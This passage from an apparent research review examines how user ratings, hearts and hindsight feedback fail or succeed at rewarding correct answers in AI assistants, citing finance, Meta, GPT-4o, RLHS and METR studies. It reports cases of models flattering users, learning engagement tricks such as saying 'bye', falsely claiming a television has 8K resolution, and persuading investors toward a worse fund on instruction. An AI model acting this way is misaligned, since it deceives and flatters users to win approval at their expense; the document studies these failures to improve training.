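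*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that clients had trouble telling a better adviser from a worse one. University participants played investors with assigned goals, discussed four shares with a chatbot and then ranked the shares. The study compared their rankings with a financial expert's for the same goals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People advised by a generic chatbot scored 0.11, and people whose chatbot had first asked about their goals scored 0.31. When the chatbot had misunderstood the goals, the score fell to −0.23, which means its advice pushed people towards the wrong shares.

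Yet participants rated the generic and the personalised chatbot much the same. Of seven questions about trust, usefulness and satisfaction, only the one about information provided showed a clear difference. With only 29 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and most of the other averages also favoured the better chatbot. In a second comparison, participants were keener to reuse an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one, although the rankings they made with the extroverted one agreed less with the expert's (0.12 against 0.26). The researchers reported no significance test for this difference in agreement, and it may be due to chance.

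The strongest evidence of harm is a much larger experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Each investor chose an amount to invest in each of six periods and then one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% at the end. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, investing 45 units leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1, in Fund A and (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8, in Fund B. Investing 100 units leaves 89.2 in Fund A and 91.2 in Fund B. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so the better fund for a given amount is the same whatever the market does. The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and did not tell investors about this instruction.

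| Advice | Investors who chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 87.2% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34.4% |
| Lay person promoting the better fund | 80.1% |
| Lay person promoting the worse fund | 48.8% |

About a third of investors rejected the chatbot's bad recommendation, and 13% rejected its good one. Telling investors that their bank had supplied the chatbot and might profit from their choice made no significant difference. Investors' payment depended on the result, so those who followed the bad advice lost real money, though only about 2–3% of the fund's value at the amounts above.

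The arithmetic takes a minute with a calculator, so this was a search task by the definitions used here, but most investors treated it as a credence task. Among those who had invested enough for fund B to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot argued for fund A.

Ordinary assistants are not told to mislead users. When the researchers asked the same model 1,000 times which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time. The experiment therefore measures how far people would follow bad advice, not how often they receive it. Training on user approval could still teach a model to give worse advice, because investors were nearly as receptive to bad advice as to good.

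### The subjects compared

A blank in the table below means none of these studies measured the figure. In the finance row, choosing the other fund counts as rejecting the advice, and in the health row, low-accuracy answers count as wrong. The last column applies only to correctness, except in the row on style and tone.

| Subject and judges | Detection rate | Right answers rejected | Strength of evidence | Can ratings reward correctness? |
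|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and tone, judged by the user | | | Moderate; no single right answer | Yes, where the user's taste is the standard |
| Preserving meaning in an edit | | | Weak; nobody tested whether users notice | Unknown; compare the two versions separately |
| Code, judged by programmers | 49% reading assertions; 52–70% running programs | 26% for assertions | Moderate; two experiments with older models | Partly; add tests |
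| Data analysis, judged by non-programmers | 0% on one flaw, 50% on another | | Weak; ten people in the main survey | No |
| Facts, with the source text at hand | 30–59% | | Moderate; long passages and a short time limit | Partly, if raters read the source |
| Health, judged by lay people | 13% | 5% | Moderate; an old model and soft labels, but newer work agrees | No |
| Law, judged by lay people | | | None on correctness; good on preference | Unknown; run an audit first |
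| Choosing a fund, judged by lay investors | 34% | 13% | Strong for this one choice; the chatbot had orders to persuade | No |

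## What thumbs and reactions in live products measure

A rater audit tests people the developer recruited. Once an assistant is in use, the developer also gets feedback from people using it for their own tasks. These users tap a thumb or a heart, choose between two answers, or reply that the assistant used the wrong spreadsheet. The product also records their behavior, such as whether they return the following week. Meta and OpenAI have both trained assistants on signals like these and described the results.

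### Who leaves a rating

Users rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. Meta's heart reactions were rarer, at about 0.1% of messages.

The few users who leave ratings may differ from the rest. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) reports that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post online reviews than people with ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 800 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer gets eight thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. Then 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users were satisfied.

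Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem using answers scored by GPT-4, about 62% of which counted as satisfactory. When they made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, only 26% of the ratings were positive. They partly corrected for this using rough figures for how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Their corrected estimate of the share of satisfactory answers was 55%, with a plausible range from 38% to 72%.

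In that simulation, every user who rated an answer judged it correctly. The correction estimates what the ratings would have been if every user had given one, so with real users it would also reproduce their approval of wrong answers.

Ratings of Claude show how approval can depend on what users notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their values. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had already adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users who regretted a message knew something had gone wrong, while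 most of those with false beliefs did not.

The classifier made mistakes, such cases were rare, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, we would expect this pattern if users penalise only the harms they recognise.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts from several signals available at Meta, partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

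Meta trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with a heart to 10% to give the model enough to learn from. The model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on the heart model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, which Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions (an A/B test) and collected at least a million prompts for each.

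| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare even after the 28% gain, rising from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers. The loss in helpfulness is a drop in a reward model's score, which doesn't measure how many more mistakes the assistant made.

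The use of "bye" spread because people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The reward model learned this association, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

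Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Someone who wants company can tell whether a reply feels warm, so a heart is a reasonable measure of warmth.

A heart is much weaker evidence that an answer is factually correct. Han and colleagues read through the training data and found that users also gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They give no figure for this weakness. The reward model's fairly small size and the scarcity of hearts outside sociable conversation may partly explain it. But even a model that predicted hearts perfectly would reproduce users' mistakes about which answers are correct.

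The heart model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but the rate of safety violations still rose from 11.4% in the baseline to 12.8% in the moderate version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had praised a "shit on a stick" business idea as genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it.

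OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as some annotators do.

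This was an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it based on that result.

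The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery, because OpenAI's tests with users track thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If users enjoy flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same preference then makes the new version look like an improvement in the test.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, without explaining how.

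Removing thumbs from training would not have stopped them from influencing which model users received. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a LessWrong post, argues that a company which repeatedly releases whichever version does best with users is optimising for keeping them, even if no reward model contains that goal. The post gives no measurements, but the mechanism requires only that versions differ and that the company keeps the winners. Han and colleagues propose using predicted hearts to help decide which versions to release, combined with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

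A primary reward signal may also be a weaker safeguard than OpenAI's account suggests. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that validated a doubtful belief or made a personal decision for the user. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers barely changed the rate of such behaviour. The reward model did not favour these answers, as users appear to, but it did little to discourage them.

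### What users write back

Users also respond in words, far more often than they tap a thumb. At Google, a language model detected feelings about the previous answer in about 8% of exchanges, negative in around 7% and positive in 1%. Nam and colleagues warn that these messages still reflect the user's perception. A programmer can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

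Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that praise from users does not always indicate a good response. In two public collections of conversations, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering a harmful request it should have refused.

Complaints looked more promising because they can describe what went wrong, but training on answers written with their help had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write new answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer, giving it either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They then trained two small models on the new answers. With complaints from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations, including the complaint raised Mistral 7B's score from 5.8 to 6.3 on the short questions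 of the benchmark MT-Bench, but lowered its score from 52 to 32 on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. The other model's scores moved in the same directions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes may have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Or the grading may have been at fault, since GPT-4 graded both benchmarks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) investigated the second possibility in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from a strong OpenAI model. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer, inserting the fault in a different way each time, for a total of 2,000. For example, it could shorten a database command for deleting inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. The same model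 also wrote the kind of correction a user might send. Two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer with and without the correction.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, excluding praise and requests that reflected only personal taste. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong for other users. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem.

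| Source of the feedback | Gemini without feedback | Gemini with feedback | Qwen without feedback | Qwen with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of an inserted fault | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real user | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

A stronger Google model then compared the two revised answers. In cases with real feedback where only the answer written with that feedback fixed the problem, the judge model picked the fixed answer 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. In the rest, it picked the unfixed answer or rated the two as tied.

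The judge could detect such faults when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to a copy with an inserted fault at least 96% of the time. Revised answers also differ in layout, wording and tone, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that these differences distracted the judge. An AI judge could therefore make useful feedback look worthless, and may have done so in the earlier study. This is unproven, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model on the feedback.

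The results for real users are also less reliable than those for inserted faults. An AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its chance-corrected agreement with a human was 0.81 out of 1 on the inserted faults, but only 0.24 on the real feedback. The model checked whether the revision did what the user had asked for, so if a user "corrected" a right answer to a wrong one, a revision that made the change would count as a fix. The simulated corrections didn't have this problem, because the model that wrote them had inserted the faults itself.

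### Thanks for a failed task

A model that learns directly from users' reactions also has to interpret them. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that some judge had accepted. The study covers 127 simulated runs of up to a year, all with simulated users.

Most runs took place in an online shop where simulated shoppers knew whether they had received the right product. When the model's work was judged by the true outcome, its test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell.

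Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the shoppers' reactions. One version scored polite reactions as successes. If a shopper wanted loafers, received nothing, and warmly thanked the assistant for trying before leaving, this judge would give the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed to scores of 3 or less after the first night, in which each had trained on one to three such failures.

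An improved version first checked whether the shopper had clearly judged the result. It mistook shoppers giving up or complaining politely for success 1% of the time, down from 16% for the previous version. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 the model reached when it learned from true outcomes. By day 60, those four had dropped to between 9 and 22. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day, and Kongsilp could not establish whether having so few caused the decline.

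The improved judge did worse in simulated customer service, where customers could not see the company's database. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights, then thanked it even though it had not completed the task. The judge correctly classified the thanks as approval, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the assistant had failed at the task. The larger of two models trained on these conversations went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% over 30 days.

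That fall has causes besides the customers' ignorance, because the same model also dropped to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised, with scores of 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from thanks. These were very small models, and larger ones may do better. But no model can learn from a customer's thanks whether the flights are cancelled if the customer doesn't know.

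### Approval, complaints and corrections

It is useful for developers to distinguish between approval, complaints and specific corrections. A thumbs-up from the freelancer who asked about the tax rule for a spare room can help improve tone and layout, but it is not evidence that the answer got the rule right.

A complaint contains more information. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the fault. The freelancer might also reject a correct answer because it says the rent isn't deductible. A developer can use complaints to choose which answers an accountant should check, without assuming they are all wrong.

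Someone else can check a specific correction, such as a message that the limit changed in April. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the value of this extra detail on a smaller sample of inserted faults.

| Information given to the model | Faults Gemini fixed | Faults Qwen fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

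All the feedback in this test was accurate, but feedback from real users may not be. An accountant should confirm the April change before the developer trains on it. If the correction is right, the developer can also add the question to its tests to check whether later versions make the same mistake. Before this check, the developer will need to discard many messages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints and corrections from real conversations, and a model classified fewer than half of them as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

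Corrections also come only from users who notice an error. The freelancer's question might get no corrections for years, either because the assistant answers it well or because nobody who asks it knows the rule. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of corrections as evidence that the assistant's tax answers are right.

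## Asking again once the result is known

Some users discover an error only after they have rated the answer. A family may give an itinerary a thumbs-up on Monday, then find the museum closed when they visit on Saturday. For experience tasks like this one, a developer can ask for another rating once the user knows the result. This hindsight rating can reward correctness where an immediate rating can't, provided the user can tell from the result whether the answer was good.

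### Collecting a hindsight rating

For example, when a tenant asks for a letter demanding the return of a deposit, the developer stores the request, the letter and a date by which the landlord should have replied, perhaps six weeks later. On that date, the developer asks the tenant whether they sent the letter, whether they changed it first, and whether they got the deposit back, and only then asks for a rating. If the tenant never sent the letter or rewrote most of it, the developer discards the rating. Otherwise, it credits the rating to the original letter.

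Even a short delay is a nuisance. After six weeks, the developer may have a new model that writes different letters, so the ratings would apply to a model the developer no longer trains.

Many tenants won't reply. Suppose 30% do, and 70% of those got their deposit back. If none of the others got theirs back, the true success rate is 21%, and if all of them did, it is 91%. If 90% replied, with the same 70% success among them, the range would narrow to between 63% and 73%. So a developer learns more by following up with a few hundred randomly chosen tenants, and paying them to answer, than by sending everyone a form that most will ignore.

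Luck makes the replies that do arrive weaker evidence of whether the assistant's work was sound. Suppose landlords return the deposit after 60% of legally sound letters and 50% of unsound ones, and half of all letters are sound. A returned deposit then raises the chance that a letter was sound from 50% to only about 55%. This noise averages out over many letters, but slowly. If one version of the assistant wrote only sound letters and another only unsound ones, comparing 200 letters from each would detect the difference about half the time. Comparing 400 from each would detect it about four times in five.

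A tenant whose deposit came back also can't know whether the landlord would have paid without a letter. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a system that routes messages. Sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been. A developer can partly address this by randomly giving each tenant one of two acceptable kinds of letter and comparing the results. This shows which kind works better on average, though individual tenants still can't know whether their letter is why the landlord paid.

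### Simulating the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to avoid the wait by having a language model simulate what happens after the user acts on the advice. They built three settings in which a chatbot advises on shopping, restaurants or online courses. The user picks one of three options or none. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, while the user has to ask about the features.

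In one shopping example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Television A costs $1,860 and has it, C costs $1,438 and has it, and B costs $1,010 but its resolution is unspecified. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

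Buying C therefore scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. A chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome recommended C.

In training, Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model, was used instead of human raters. It played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the service at two shops. It based immediate ratings only on the conversations, but before giving hindsight ratings it was also told whether the product the customer had bought met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train smaller Llama models, either through a reward model or with direct preference optimisation, which does not need one. The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

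| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate ratings, no reward model | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight ratings, no reward model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, and that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern with a newer model, Llama 3 8B.

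### Keeping the assistant's claims out of the simulation

The method depends on what information the simulator is given. If that includes the conversation in which the chatbot falsely described television B as 8K, the simulator might well generate an outcome in which the customer goes home and enjoys an 8K picture. The false claim would then get a good rating in hindsight as well as immediately, and training would reinforce it.

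Liang and colleagues therefore let the conversation affect what the customer buys, but not what happens after the purchase. The simulator works from the product and its actual features, so although it can still make mistakes, the chatbot can't cause a favourable one by making a false claim. When the researchers used the small Llama 2 model itself as a less accurate simulator, utility was still positive, at 0.12 with a reward model.

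This removes the reward for lying about a product, but a simulator with a consistent bias could still distort the advice. If it wrongly predicted that every cheap dishwasher would break within a month, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive ones. Shopping outcomes were also easy to simulate, because the table already contained the answer. To simulate what follows from a tax answer, a model would have to apply the tax rule correctly, and a developer with such a model could use it to check the answer directly.

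How far ahead the simulation has to look depends on when the consequences arrive. In the paper's mathematical model, each step into the future counts for less than the one before by a factor γ. If a rating covers the first N steps, the share of the largest possible difference in utility that it can miss is at most

γ^(N+1)

If γ is 0.9 per month, a rating after one year can miss up to 25% of that difference, and a rating after two years up to 7%. This guarantee helps little with a pension, where a saver may see no consequences for the first 20 years.

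Even when users see an accurate outcome, they learn only about the option they chose. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the more expensive one and found that it had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested ratings from a simulated customer who received full information about all three options. This aligned satisfaction more closely with utility, but real shoppers seldom get that information.

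### The test with real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
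|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the result was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared only the first ratings would have found the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those first ratings had no significant correlation with the shoppers' utility.

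The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular size of effect. Participants received $1.10 for about five minutes of imaginary shopping, and the researchers told them outright whether the product was suitable, whereas someone who buys a real television may never find out that it isn't 8K. The training ratings also didn't come from people. In a separate check, the language model's preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but ten is a small sample, and each scenario had a definite requirement that made the right choice clear.

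Fine-tuning on shopping conversations alone also affected other tasks. On hallucination tests, the original Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50. This suggests that the chatbot learned something broader than product facts, but nobody has shown that the gain would persist in a large modern assistant trained on many other signals.

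### Learning from events

Forecasts avoid several of these difficulties. If an assistant puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the developer can find out whether it rained without asking the user. The forecast doesn't change the weather, so a single outcome can score every forecast the assistant might have made. Developers can also avoid waiting by asking about events that have already happened, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that such events may appear in a model's pretraining data, which would let the model recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

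The developer needs a rule for scoring probabilities, because a 70% forecast of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains. The usual rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026).

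The same rule works for the confidence an assistant attaches to an answer. Suppose its answers to some type of question are right 30% of the time. If it claims to be 90% sure, the expected squared error is

0.3 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.57

If it claims 30%, the expected error is

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

If the assistant has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives the lowest expected error. For a true probability p and a stated probability q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends only on how uncertain the question is, and the first is zero when the assistant states its real chance of being right. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

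A proper scoring rule still needs true outcomes. If a developer used thumbs-up ratings instead, the assistant would score best by stating the probability that the user would approve of its answer. In the earlier tax example, where 30% of answers were right and users caught 30% of the errors, that probability was 79%.

Under an ordinary correctness reward, an answer that is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average, however confident the assistant sounds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the squared error in the assistant's stated confidence from that reward. If an answer has probability p of being right and the assistant states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The assistant therefore gains both from choosing the answer most likely to be right and from stating that probability accurately.

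*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of scoring rule matters here. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If an assistant gives the answer that is right 30% of the time and honestly states 30% confidence, it would score 0.3 minus an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.61, or about −0.31. It could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and claiming 0% confidence, which scores 0. With the squared error, the honest attempt scores 0.09, which is better than the deliberately wrong answer.

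*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score to train a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model read a question about an event, stated a probability and received the negative Brier score as its reward. When it failed to give a usable number, one version of the training gave it −1, the worst possible reward, and another gave it −0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. Under the milder penalty, an honest forecast never does worse on average than failing to answer, because the average Brier score for an honest forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

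According to the forecasting survey, one 14-billion-parameter model trained on proper scores matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Another project trained a model on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories, but nobody had yet tested that model with real money or in tournaments against experts. Since then, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) has compared five proper rules, which all reward honesty but weight errors differently across the range of probabilities. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the correctness reward, and uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning as well as in its final answer.

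For the council planner asking about schools in 2045, a developer could train on events whose outcomes are known within months and hope that the honesty carries over to longer-term forecasts. The developer could not check this directly for decades.

### When experience misleads

Hindsight ratings assume that people who have lived through a result can judge it. Programming looks like a favourable case, since programmers who finish a task know how long it took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers also know if AI made them faster.

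Sixteen programmers contributed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw determined whether they could use AI tools for each task.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they were not generally bad at judging time. They also recorded the actual times themselves. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

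The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect. The programmers believed they had made a saving of 20%, which is still far outside that interval.

The result is also specific to early 2025 and to programmers who knew their projects extremely well. METR started a second trial that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

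In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot compared only these two models, so it can't show how much time either one saves compared with working without AI.

It remains unclear whether programmers now judge the benefit more accurately. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. The researchers looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. Two of the seven had public work the researchers could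 inspect, and the researchers concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR knew of no study besides its 2025 trial that had compared self-reports with measurements for the same people.

### Feeling taught

Students can misjudge a benefit in the same way. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, researchers randomly assigned physics students to a polished lecture or a class where they worked actively on the material, then swapped the groups for a later class. After each class, according to the Harvard Gazette, students said how much they felt they had learned and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. They felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active classes.

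The mismatch doesn't always occur. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar trial in which medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning, though the difference in subject could also explain the different result.

AI tutoring can create the same problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some used a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some had no AI. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. The hints largely prevented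 this harm. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students' sense of how much they had learned didn't match their results. A student asked for a hindsight rating before the exam might therefore have praised the chatbot even though it had harmed their learning.

Experience sometimes corrects a mistaken belief. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without access to AI predicted that it would raise their test scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students given access predicted 3.0, and the measured gain was 3.9. These are averages, so they don't show that individual students knew how much AI had helped them. Both groups underestimated their total scores by about 14 points, so the students with access estimated AI's contribution more accurately than the scores themselves. METR's programmers, by contrast,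 could predict their times but misjudged how AI affected those times.

Requests for help with learning or working faster can therefore look like experience tasks but turn out to be credence tasks. A programmer can see whether the repaired code runs, but not how long the repair would have taken without AI. A student can tell whether an explanation was easy to follow, but may not know how much of it they will remember. The same is true of advice on negotiating a salary, because the user sees the final offer but not the one they would have received without the advice.

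For such tasks, a developer should replace the hindsight rating with a measurement wherever it can. The developer of a tutoring product could give students a short test a week later, without the assistant, and compare the scores of students randomly given different kinds of help. Asking them how much they had learned would be easier, but it could favour the wrong kind of help.

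## What keeps human experts honest when clients cannot judge them

Patients, car owners and people facing lawsuits have long depended on experts whose work they can't judge. Several institutions limit how far these experts can take advantage of their clients. An AI developer can copy some of these institutions when choosing a training signal, but others work only on a person or company with something to lose.

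### Cheating in practice

An expert can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment) or billing for work not done (overcharging). Economists measure such cheating by sending out test customers, and *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews the results. In a Swiss study, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Other experts adapted to what the client seemed able to detect. In Athens, taxi drivers took passengers who seemed new to the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. They overcharged 22% of passengers who seemed not to know the fare system, compared with 6% of the others. At German computer repair shops, customers who guessed the fault correctly paid the same as those who said nothing, but customers who guessed wrong paid twice as much.

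### A laboratory market

Two of the institutions, liability and verifiability, are easy to confuse. Liability rules out undertreatment by obliging the expert to solve the client's problem. Verifiability rules out overcharging by letting the client see what the expert did, as when a mechanic hands over the old parts. Neither lets the client find out what they needed.

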